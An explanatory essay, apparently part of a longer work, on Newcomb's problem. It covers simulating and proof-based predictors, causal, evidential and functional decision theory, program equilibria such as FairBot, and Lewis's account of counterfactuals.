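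Whether a chooser can rely on the predictor's record depends on what causes the predictor's mistakes. Neal imagines a highly accurate simulation followed by a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. These mistakes don't depend on what kind of person you are, so you have no reason to think the prediction is more likely to fail for you than for anyone else. If the assistant makes a mistake one time in ten, the gain from taking only one box under CDT falls only to ½ × 800,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $399,500. But if the simulation goes wrong whenever somebody thinks of a particular argument, a chooser who thinks of that argument can't rely on the predictor's record.

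The possibility that you are in the simulation also weakens the argument that you should take both boxes because a friend who can see into the opaque box would want you to. Neal points out that if you are in the simulation, your friend may not be there. If he is there and understands the situation, he will tell you to take one box.

Since EDT and CDT agree here, the case can't show which of them is right. Neal adds that the case removes a source of support for EDT. People find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong, but he thinks only a simulating predictor could be that accurate, and with such a predictor CDT also recommends one-boxing. This defends CDT against the charge that it gives the wrong answer, but it doesn't explain the intuition for one-boxing, because most people who favour one box have never considered that they might be simulations.

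A strict reader could object that this is not Newcomb's problem, because the chooser isn't sure that the box has already been filled. Neal accepts that one can read the problem as requiring the chooser to be sure. He would then say that a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible, which is close to Mackie's view.

### Consciousness, odds and concern for the real chooser

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, so a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious. Someone who rejects functionalism may think that the simulation would be a philosophical zombie, which behaves just like a person but has no experiences. Since she knows that she has experiences, she concludes that she is real. Neal thinks that she should then treat the predictor like one that sorts people into categories, and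 take both boxes. But the simulation will go through the same steps, declare itself conscious and take both boxes, so she should expect the opaque box to be empty.

Aaronson tries to avoid the question of consciousness. In the blog post he defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* defends this idea by arguing that no test could distinguish a perfect predictor of your actions from a second copy of you. That may be true of tests from the outside, but a definition can't settle whether you could be the thing inside the predictor, which is what you want to know.

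*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) goes further. It suggests that perhaps you should think you might be the prediction even if the predictor runs no simulation, because the prediction matches what you do. It is hard to accept that this holds for every kind of predictor. A predictor that looks up your birthplace and brain volume in a table contains nothing that deliberates, and it is hard to see how you could be an entry in that table.

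The argument doesn't require anyone to be sure of functionalism, though. Let s be the chance that you are the simulation. CDT recommends one box when

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

which means when s is above 1/1,001. If you would put s at one half supposing that simulations are conscious, and at zero supposing that they aren't, you should take one box as long as you think functionalism has more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of being true. The result depends heavily on the prizes. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, s would have to exceed 1/11, and functionalism would need a chance of about 18 per cent.

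The even odds are also open to dispute. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates you and follows the simulation's choice. If it lands heads, the predictor runs no simulation and fills the box at random. This predictor is right 75 per cent of the time. Estimating the probability that you are the simulation resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin determines whether a sleeper wakes once or twice, and she does not remember the first waking when she wakes again. Some philosophers, called halfers, would say that the coin is fair and you have learned nothing new, so tails has probability ½ and you are the simulation with probability ¼. Thirders would count three equally likely positions (real after heads, real after tails and simulated after tails), which makes the probability ⅓. On CDT, taking one box is better by $249,250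 for a halfer and by about $332,667 for a thirder, so CDT recommends one box on either view.

If you may be in a simulation, you may also wonder what else is unreal. One reader told Aaronson that a simulated world can't contain a box whose contents are truly fixed, since whoever runs the simulation can change them at any time. Aaronson answered that your goal is to increase the earnings of the real chooser, whose boxes obey ordinary physical laws. Neal says that the possibility that there is no real chooser and no money would be a serious worry in practice, but he sets it aside. When Aaronson returned to the subject in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a reader asked what the simulated chooser finds when she opens the box. Another suggested that the predictor could end the simulation once it knew the choice. In that case, anyone who sees inside the box can conclude that she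 is real, but only after she has chosen.

A simulated chooser whose existence is about to end may not care how much money somebody else receives. If she would be completely indifferent, she should decide as though she were real, because nothing she cares about depends on her choice if she is simulated. CDT then again recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone whose thoughts are almost the same as the real chooser's and who is never sure that she isn't the real chooser. He even doubts that it is coherent. He argues that people change from minute to minute, so a person who cared only about exactly who she is now would have no reason to care about her own future.

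The last argument is not convincing. Your future self will develop out of you, but the real chooser does not develop out of the simulation. Both develop out of the person whom the predictor scanned, so you could care about your own future and not about a duplicate's. But Neal's conclusion requires very little concern for the duplicate. Suppose a chooser thinks she is equally likely to be the real one or the simulation. CDT still recommends one box if, as a simulation, she would value each dollar the real chooser receives at more than a thousandth of a dollar of her own. If she planned to give the money to charity, her interests and the real chooser's don't conflict.

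### Copying people and copying programs

Even an ideal predictor cannot make a perfect copy of you, because quantum physics does not allow any process to copy an unknown quantum state and leave the original undisturbed. This result is called the no-cloning theorem. In a world that obeyed classical physics, by contrast, the predictor could measure the position and velocity of every molecule in your body as precisely as it liked without disturbing you. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* distinguishes the no-cloning limit from the better-known randomness of quantum measurements. Despite that randomness, someone who knew the exact quantum state of your brain could calculate the probability of each choice you might make, but no-cloning may prevent anyone from learning that state.

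It is unclear whether microscopic events in the brain matter for predicting choices. Aaronson doubts that the brain is a quantum computer, but he takes seriously the possibility that it amplifies such events enough to affect what people do. Neal guesses that a predictor could in principle measure enough to create a conscious being very like you. But he thinks that for some people this being would quite often choose differently, because a decision can depend on details as fine as the timing of a reaction, though nobody yet knows whether he is right.

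The limit is a bigger problem for near-perfect prediction than for the argument for one-boxing. For CDT to recommend one box, the simulation has to be good enough to leave you unsure whether you are the real chooser or the simulated one, but it need not always choose as you do. Neal does, however, find it hard to imagine a simulation that convincing being right only 70 per cent of the time.

Neal considers choosers that are artificial intelligences. A program on a digital computer is much easier to copy than a person, because engineers design computers so that their state can be read and duplicated exactly. If the room in which the program deliberates is also artificial, with no video from the outside world, the predictor can run a copy of the program in the same room on a faster computer and be right every time.

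Neal regards this as a different problem, and he is not sure that a program should choose as a person should. If two computers run the same program in identical artificial rooms, there might be two conscious beings or only one. If there are two, a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors might also contain two. If there is only one, it is unclear whether a barely visible difference in the colour of one room would make a second. The even odds assume that there are two beings and that you are one of them. If there is only one, its decision determines both the prediction and the act, and on CDT taking one box gains the full $999,000.

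### Choosers who randomize

A simulation can predict some choices that seem random to the chooser. Suppose you decide to take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You don't know which choice you'll make until you add them up, but the simulated chooser adds up the same digits and makes the same choice. Neal notes that a simulation of the whole room might even reproduce the toss of a coin.

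Constructor Theory gives the example of an automaton that chooses by measuring a particle in a superposition, a state that leaves the result open until the measurement. No predictor can foresee every such choice without violating quantum mechanics, and simulating the measurement does not settle the real result. A creative decision is unpredictable in a different sense, because once a perfect simulation has made it, the original's decision is settled too.

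What, then, would it mean to predict the choice of someone who takes one box with probability p? Nozick's rule, which leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes, penalizes such people without predicting what they will do. One could instead count a prediction as correct if it names the more probable act. Aaronson has the predictor put the million in the box with the same probability p. The expected payoff is then

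1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1. EDT therefore recommends taking one box for certain. CDT, if the chooser is sure that she is real, recommends taking both for certain, so the conflict between the theories remains. But Neal points out that the predictor's accuracy can now be as low as one half. At p = ½, the prediction and the act are like two separate coin tosses.

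A predictor that ran one simulation with an independent coin would automatically follow Aaronson's rule. Cooper and colleagues raise the possibility that a predictor with access to a program's source code could work out p without waiting to see which act the simulation performs. The simulated coin toss would then have no effect on the box, and the simulated chooser could influence the prediction only by settling on p. Cooper and colleagues try to adapt their approach to such a predictor, but the resulting advice is unintuitive and incompatible with the best policy.

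### Three simulations and a majority vote

If one simulation is unreliable, the predictor might run several and go with the majority. Neal works out the case of three simulations. The real chooser and all three simulated ones take one box with probability p, and each randomizes independently. The probability that at least two of the three simulations take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real chooser's expected payoff is

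u = 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p)

To find the best p, set the derivative of u to zero:

6,000,000p(1 − p) − 1,000 = 0

This gives p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, and the solution with the highest payoff is p = 0.99983. The chooser should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which adds 17 cents on average. A single simulation that takes both boxes is outvoted, so the predictor leaves the box empty only if at least two simulations take both. That risk costs the chooser about 8 cents on average, so the expected payoff is $1,000,000.08.

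The gain is tiny, but it shows that randomizing can be better than always taking one box. Neal also thinks it refutes the idea that the real and simulated choosers are one person and must always make the same choice.

A chooser who doesn't know which of the four she is can find the same value of p. She is real with probability ¼, and then taking one box costs her $1,000. With probability ¾ she is simulated, and her vote matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from taking one box is therefore

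−¼ × 1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

This is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, as before. The table gives the results for several values of p.

| Probability of taking one box (p) | Expected payoff | Gain from taking one box, for a chooser who expects the others to use p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000.00 | −$250 |
| 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 | $0 |
| 0.99 | $999,712 | $14,600 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $374,750 |
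| 0 | $1,000 | −$250 |

Neal observes that p = 0.99983 is stable, because you would have reason to lower a slightly higher probability and raise a slightly lower one. But his formula has another stable solution at p = 0. If you are certain that all the others will take both boxes, your single vote can't change the prediction, so on CDT you should take both as well. Everyone then reasons correctly, and the real chooser gets $1,000. You should switch to one box, however, if you think each of the others has more than about one chance in 6,000 of taking one box.

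Cooper and colleagues prove a general result with the same weakness. They call a policy ratifiable if CDT gives you no reason to depart from it once you expect to follow it. They show that if the behaviour of the predictor, or of anyone else who resembles you, varies smoothly with your own probabilities, there are always beliefs about where you might be that make the best policy ratifiable. But other policies may be ratifiable too.

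One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only she cooperates. She thinks Theodora is like her but less decisive. The connection between their choices is the same as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea for each decision and followed the majority five times out of six. Dorothea can therefore suppose that she is the real Dorothea with probability 1/7 and one of the six simulations with probability 6/7.

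Given these beliefs, CDT accepts three policies. Dorothea can cooperate with probability 0.88, the best policy available, which is worth about 2.19 to her. She can always defect, which is worth 2.08. Or she can cooperate with probability 0.36, the worst policy available, which is worth 1.68. Believing that she may be a simulation lets her justify the best policy but doesn't lead her to it. She also has little reason to believe it, since Theodora isn't simulating anybody.

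The method fails if a small change in your probabilities can cause a jump in how the other party behaves. Cooper and colleagues show that in some such cases, no reasonable beliefs about where you are would make the best policy ratifiable. Nozick's rule for randomizers involves such a jump. Someone certain to take one box gets the million, but someone who uses a lottery with a 99.9 per cent chance of one-boxing gets nothing from the opaque box.

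## A predictor that reasons about the chooser's program

If the chooser is a program, a predictor who has its code may be able to work out what it will do without running it. Suppose the program follows EDT. It studies the evidence for a week, estimates the predictor's accuracy, and chooses the act with the higher expected value. The predictor doesn't need to know what the program will read. If the code guarantees an estimate above 0.6, the program will take one box, because EDT recommends one box whenever the estimated accuracy is above 0.5005. A program that follows CDT and treats the contents of the box as fixed is just as easy to predict, because it will take both boxes whatever probability it gives to the million being there.

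This kind of predictor relies on a short proof about what the chooser's program will do. Running a program also proves what it does, according to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), but a proof can be much shorter than the run and can skip almost everything the chooser thinks about. This difference can change what CDT recommends. A chooser who faces a simulating predictor may suspect that she is the simulation, which gives her a causal reason to take one box. A short proof doesn't simulate her deliberation, so with this predictor she can be sure that her choice comes too late to affect the box. CDT then goes back to recommending both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

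Neal argued that only a simulation could be right almost every time. He was writing about people, and nobody can summarize a human brain in a few lines. If a program's code is simple enough, a predictor can be perfectly accurate by proving what the program will choose, without simulating it. But some programs have no such shortcut, and no general method can establish what every program will do.

### A predictor that reads the chooser's probabilities

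Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a predictor that neither simulates the chooser nor proves anything about it. Their chooser is a learning program designed to plan for the worst case when it cannot assign probabilities. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the program settles on a policy, which is a probability p of taking one box, and then picks an act at random with that probability. The predictor simply reads p. If its accuracy setting is α, it predicts one-boxing with probability

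(2α − 1)p + (1 − α)

When α is 1, this is p itself, and when α is ½, it is ½ whatever the policy. The opaque box contains 10 or nothing and the visible box contains 1, so the expected payoff is

10 × [(2α − 1)p + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

Raising p from 0 to 1 changes the payoff by 20α − 11. The program therefore does best by always taking one box when α is above 0.55 and always taking both when α is below 0.55, and it did this in the experiment.

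Aryal and colleagues' program passes its policy to the environment, which uses it to make the prediction, so the policy is a cause of the prediction. A causal decision theorist who could choose a policy on those terms would also choose one-boxing, though Aryal and colleagues say that CDT would have taken both boxes and missed the large prize. Burgess likewise recommends committing to one box while you can still influence the predictor. The program had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it did not learn to take one box from experience. At α = 1, the predictor follows Aaronson's rule for choosers who randomize, so the prediction depends on the policy but not on the act.

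### Two calculators

When a predictor proves something about your program before you run it, your act does not cause the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that the prediction still depends on your decision and that you should take this into account when you choose. They compare you and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both used to add 6288 and 1048. If you see 7336 on one, you can be almost sure the other shows it too, although neither affects the other.

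When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. A function here is a rule that assigns an output to every input, and different devices, such as two calculators, can compute the same one. Occasional errors, such as a cosmic ray corrupting one calculator's display, weaken the connection but don't remove it. The calculators also need no shared history. If aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would give the same answer as ours, so subjunctive dependence does not require a common cause.

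Two calculators can also be alike without any such connection. If one in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a different colour for the Paris calculator would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. But if a scribe in Paris copies down whatever the calculator there displays, what the scribe writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Yudkowsky and Soares regard causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

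The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, which is 5,050, helps to separate three ways in which two systems can agree.

| How the two systems are related | Example | A predictor of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| They run the same process | Both add the numbers one at a time | Simulates the chooser step by step |
| They compute the same function in different ways | One adds the numbers, and the other works out 100 × 101 ÷ 2 | Proves what the chooser's program will do |
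| They agree by accident | One adds the numbers, and the other is a price tag that reads 5,050 | Always expects two-boxing and happens to meet a two-boxer |

A good practical test of whether two systems compute the same function is to change the input and see whether they still agree. If you asked for the sum up to 101 instead, the first two pairs would still agree, on 5,151, but the price tag would not change. Similarly, if the visible box held two million dollars, almost any chooser would take both boxes, and a predictor with a good model of the chooser would expect that.

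A predictor might not compute the chooser's whole function. The one who proved that the EDT program would take one box worked out the program's output for a single input, and might not know how it would choose a holiday. But only that one output matters for filling the box. Yudkowsky and Soares do not require a simulation either, and say the predictor might use a mental model of the chooser or notes on scratch paper.

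### Choosing the output of a function

Functional decision theory (FDT) applies this idea to choice. On FDT, you should ask which output of your decision function would have the best results, and imagine everything that subjunctively depends on that output changing with it. In the notation used for the other theories,

F(a) = Σ P(s, if your decision function had output a) × u(a, s)

Yudkowsky and Soares work out the case of a predictor with an accuracy of 0.99 that has a good model of the chooser:

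F(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

F(two boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

FDT therefore recommends one-boxing and gives the same figures as EDT. But the two theories disagree about the smoking lesion. The lesion that causes cancer does not compute whether Susan will smoke, so on FDT she should treat her chance of cancer as fixed and enjoy smoking. The same reasoning applies to Neal's predictor that sorts people by birthplace and brain volume. The contents of the box don't depend on the output of the chooser's function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

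To show that the lesion and the predictor differ, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal decision theorist two binding commitments. One, taking effect before the prediction, would make her take a single box. The other, taking effect before the cancer spreads, would stop her smoking. She would accept the first because it makes the million more likely, and refuse the second because it does nothing for her health. The difference is real, but CDT already explains it, since the first commitment causes the prediction and the second does not cause the cancer.

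The harder problem for FDT is what its formula means. If a chooser's decision function outputs one-boxing when she faces these boxes, it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. Asking what would have happened if it had output two-boxing therefore supposes something impossible, and philosophers call such a conditional a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of how to evaluate counterpossibles. They assume the chooser already has a diagram of what depends on her function's output. They also point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. A chooser who hasn't yet decided is in a similar position, because she doesn't know which output is impossible. The comparison is less helpful for a follower of FDT who is already nearly certain she will take one box but must still imagine taking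 two.

Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. You could instead suppose that you are the kind of agent who takes both boxes, since such an agent could exist. This is easier to understand, but it is close to the backtracking reading, and you would have to say how much else about you would have been different.

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the dominance argument. They say that a two-boxer who imagines taking the other act with the prediction unchanged is like someone who imagines a working calculator displaying 3159 when the sum is 7336. But calculators can break and display wrong answers, and a muscle spasm could likewise push a committed one-boxer's hand onto both boxes, leaving her with $1,001,000. The two-boxer's supposition is therefore coherent, but for someone still deliberating, it seems more natural to imagine reaching a different conclusion than to imagine a spasm,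 since the conclusion is what she is trying to settle. A causal decision theorist can agree and still say that reaching a different conclusion now would not change what is in the box. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend FDT against both older theories with further examples, but the theory still relies on subjunctive dependence.

### Programs that predict each other

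Sometimes each party tries to predict the other. Suppose Alice and Sue, Neal's two embezzlers, leave their decisions to programs, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. The payoffs are unchanged, so each woman gets a million dollars if both programs cooperate and a thousand if both defect. Moshe Tennenholtz studied such games in 2004 and called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

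CliqueBot, the simplest program that can sustain cooperation, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and no other program can exploit them. But if one copy has an extra space in its code, both defect.

A more flexible program would run the other one and make the same choice. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) observe in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that two such programs never reach an answer when they face each other. Alice's program runs Sue's, which runs Alice's, and so on for ever.

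A random cut-off ends the mutual simulation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes programs that have a small chance of acting without simulating anyone. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld designed one that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the result. With ε = 0.05, a chain of these programs is 20 runs long on average and exceeds 100 runs less than 1 per cent of the time. Eventually one program in the chain cooperates outright, and each program before it copies that result, back to the start. Both women's programs therefore always cooperate.

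Sue could not gain by submitting a program that always defects. Alice's program would then cooperate only when it acted outright, and Sue's average payoff would be

0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

which is far less than a million. Each program also predicts the other perfectly, although its simulation does not go through the same steps as the original. Alice's program might find that Sue's cooperates after a chain of three runs, while Sue's real program takes forty. They compute the same function by different processes. The random cut-off also determines what they agree on. If the programs defected outright with probability ε instead, every chain would end in defection and both programs would always defect.

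### A proof instead of a simulation

Barasz and colleagues avoid the endless chain with a program they call FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it may seem that they should also get stuck, each waiting to prove something about the other.

Let A be the statement that Alice's FairBot cooperates with Sue's, and B the statement that Sue's cooperates with Alice's. Write □X for "there is a proof of X". The code of the two programs guarantees that

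□B → A

□A → B

A proof of "A and B" would supply a proof of each, so

□(A and B) → (A and B)

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that can describe their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove □X → X (if X is provable, then X is true), then it can prove X. When X is "A and B", the system can prove that both programs cooperate. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so it cooperates.

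Löb's theorem is surprising, but its proof is short. Assume the system can prove □X → X, meaning "if X has a proof, then X". A standard technique for self-reference lets us construct a statement L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then X". Suppose that L has a proof. Then "if L has a proof, then X" also has one, and the system can verify that L has a proof, so X has a proof. X then follows from □X → X. The system has now shown that if L has a proof, then X. This is equivalent to L, so L has a proof, and X follows.

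No similar argument shows that two FairBots defect against each other. Each defects only if it finds no proof that the other cooperates, and a consistent system of this kind can't prove that any particular statement is unprovable in it. Barasz and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to FairBot's acting on finding a proof, not on failing to find one. FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. If its axioms prove only truths, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

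A real program can't search forever. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that two FairBots that examine only proofs up to some length k still cooperate if k is large enough. If k is too small for them to find a proof, both defect. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked results of this kind with the proof-checking software Lean. Levine lists how large k must be as an open problem.

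FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, though it could defect and collect an extra $1,000. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot in effect checks whether the opponent's cooperation depends on whom it faces. What a program would do against a different opponent is a counterfactual question with a definite answer, because one can give the same code a different input. That method doesn't help a chooser who asks what the prediction would have been if her own function had given a different output to the same input.

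Barasz and colleagues call the exchange of source code analogous to Newcomb's problem. The analogy is imperfect because Sue's program reads the code Alice submits, so Alice's choice of program influences what Sue's program does. If Sue has submitted FairBot, Alice gets a million by submitting FairBot too and $1,000 by submitting a program that defects, so CDT recommends FairBot. A conflict arises only if we ask what Alice's program should do once it is running and Sue's program has read its code. If Alice's program then followed CDT and defected, Sue's FairBot could not have proved that Alice's program would cooperate, and each woman would get $1,000.

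### A chooser that can simulate the predictor

More computing power can leave a chooser worse off. In a case called "agent simulates predictor", the predictor is too slow to simulate the chooser, but it knows the chooser's decision theory and computing power. The chooser can fully simulate the predictor, so it learns the prediction and treats it as settled. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more whatever the prediction, so the chooser takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without repeating the chooser's calculations, and it leaves the opaque box empty. The chooser's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the chooser gets $1,000. If it had been known to take one box without working out the prediction first, it would have got $1,000,000.

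Two examples make the problem precise. In both, the predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that the chooser will take one box. The chooser looks for a proof that one of its acts would bring $1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, and so on down through the smaller amounts. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof.

In the first example, the predictor searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the chooser searches for proofs up to a certain length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true. The chooser can therefore prove that it will take one box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it will. The chooser concludes that one-boxing would bring a million, finds no proof of anything better, and takes one box. Because the chooser's search is finite, the predictor can trace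 it to prove that the chooser takes one box, so it puts the million in the box.

The second example swaps the two systems. The predictor searches proofs up to a certain length in ZFC, and the chooser searches in Peano arithmetic long enough to retrace everything the predictor does. The chooser can therefore prove what is in the box. If the box is full, it can prove that two-boxing brings $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it can prove that two-boxing brings $1,000, and it cannot prove that either act brings more. It takes both boxes in either case. The predictor has a short proof of this and leaves the box empty.

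Both predictions are correct. The first chooser can prove that the predictor is reliable but cannot calculate the prediction in advance, while the second can calculate the prediction but cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are sound. One could defend the second chooser by arguing that it has no reason to trust such a predictor. It is still worrying that this chooser does badly because it has time to calculate the prediction. One remedy is for it to decide before doing the calculation, but CDT gives a chooser that is about to learn what is in the box no reason to avoid finding out.

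The same disadvantage appears in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise they get nothing. One player is a person who has heard that her opponent is a powerful predicting program, and she writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, the best reply available, so it gets $1 and she gets $9, even though it is the better predictor. She only had to know that the program would predict her number and respond to it, and didn't have to simulate anything herself.

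### Where a model of the chooser begins

FDT treats a predictor that models the chooser very differently from one that relies on a trait correlated with the choice. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) doubts that the theory can draw this distinction. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only your nationality. The predictor isn't computing your decision function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that FDT therefore loses much of its appeal. He says the intuition in favour of taking one box never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

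Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, replied in a comment on MacAskill's essay that it isn't clear one should take one box when the predictor uses such weak methods. This is reasonable, because your choice doesn't make you Scottish, and Neal came to the same conclusion about his own sorting predictor. If the intuition for taking one box doesn't depend on how the predictor works, the intuition may be faulty.

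MacAskill's next objection concerns cases between a simple physical process and a predictor. Suppose a physical process inclines some people to take one box and also puts money in their boxes. This resembles the smoking lesion, so FDT recommends taking both. Now suppose that a person examines the process, sees who will take one box and fills those people's boxes. She is a predictor, so followers of FDT will presumably want to take one box, although the only change is that the causal chain now runs through a person. FDT could still recommend two boxes in both versions, because someone who only reads the state of the process is not modelling anyone's deliberation, so this example is not decisive. But we can also imagine making the process itself gradually more elaborate until it amounts to a working model of the chooser. MacAskill finds it implausible that some tiny physical change along the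 way would switch the right choice from two boxes to one.

Demski answers that every decision theory has switching points, since a small change in a probability can make a different act best. The comparison works if it can also be uncertain whether the prediction depends on your decision function. Let d be the chance that the prediction would match whatever your function output, and suppose that otherwise the prediction is fixed. The gain from taking one box is then 1,000,000d − 1,000, as it was for the cheat with the trapdoor. At the switching point the two acts are equally good, so switching between them doesn't change the expected payoff. But d is a meaningful probability only if there is a fact about whether the predictor computes your function.

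MacAskill argues that nothing about a physical device settles which function it computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it displays a minus sign only when ours does not. For 6288 + 1048, it shows −7336. The calculator is computing the negative of the sum if the minus sign means there what it means here, but it is computing the sum if the sign marks positive numbers in that country. The same would be true of a predictor's model of you, so whether FDT recommended taking one box would depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation. Under some interpretation, part of the US economy might even compute your decision function, and you would then have to imagine the economy changing with your choice.

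One reply is that the chooser needs only a correspondence she can find and exploit, and need not know which function a system really computes. The foreign calculator corresponds to ours once you add or remove a minus sign, so anyone could use it to do their accounts. Likewise, the predictor's model can output either "1" or "−1" for one-boxing, so long as that output leads to a full box. On this version of the theory, you start with the act that CDT recommends and look for likely correspondences between your decision and other things in the world. You weigh each by the probability that it holds, and depart from CDT only if you expect to gain. The correspondence can also be partial. For example, two people who would choose different holidays may still be certain to respond to a low offer in the same way.

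To test whether a correspondence holds, one can give both systems many different inputs and look for a case in which they disagree, or run randomized trials to find out whether a predictor tracks people's reasoning or only a gene. These tests rule out a correspondence between the economy and your choices. Someone could always invent a code after the fact that translates last year's share prices into your choices, but nobody can state one in advance that would still work next year.

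This reply deals well with the calculators, but it doesn't show that a chooser should take one box. Tests can establish that two programs in separate rooms have given the same answer to every question put to them. But if an experimenter changes one program's act after the predictor has filled the box, the contents stay the same. A follower of FDT says this is the wrong experiment because it changes the act without changing the function's output. A two-boxer accepts the experiment and concludes that the chooser could never have used the correspondence to affect what is in the box.

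## What a predictor that has never erred would have predicted had you chosen otherwise

The question of what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice also arises for a person whose code nobody has read. Suppose a predictor has never made a mistake, and you take only the opaque box and find the million. What would have happened if you had taken both boxes? One answer is that the million would still have been there, because it was there before you chose, and you would have left with $1,001,000. The other is that the predictor would have foreseen that choice too, so you would have found the opaque box empty and left with $1,000.

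*Contingent Free Choice* (2019) states both answers in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. On the first answer, the closest world in which you take both boxes is one where the predictor gets you wrong. On the second, it is one where the predictor gets you right. The two sides disagree only about which world is closest, but the disagreement is worth a lot of money:

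| | If the contents would have been the same | If the prediction would still have been right |
|---|---|---|
| You took one box and got $1,000,000. With both, you would have got | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| You took both boxes and got $1,000. With one, you would have got | $0 | $1,000,000 |

### Lewis's standard reading

Lewis (1979) gives the best-known defence of the first answer in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*. He begins by granting that counterfactuals are vague. For example, depending on the conversation, you can properly say that if Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but not both at once.

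Lewis borrows another example, in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thinks the second argument is correct in its context, but that people soon slip back into the first. They also tend to mark the second by saying "would have to have been" instead of the usual "would have been".

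The usual way of settling the vagueness, which Lewis calls the standard resolution, keeps the past as it was until shortly before the supposed event. A short transition is needed because a match lying a foot from the matchbox can't be struck at noon unless it starts moving a little earlier. In Newcomb's problem, the transition would take place in your head as you decide, long after the predictor has filled the box.

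Lewis thought a rule that the past stays fixed would be too rigid. It would make time travel and precognition impossible by definition, and it would not help us work out what would happen if kangaroos had no tails. He instead held that a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which its first part holds.

The philosopher Kit Fine objected that this gets obvious cases wrong. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a holocaust. But a world in which he presses it and the signal dies in the wire is surely more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied that everyday impressions of similarity are not the relevant ones. He worked backwards from counterfactuals that everybody accepts and arrived at these priorities, with the most important first:

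1. Avoid large and varied violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that people care about greatly.

The world where the signal fails counts as less similar to ours than the world in ruins. It needs an extra violation of the laws, and it still doesn't match ours perfectly afterwards, because Nixon's fingerprint is on the button and the wire is slightly warm.

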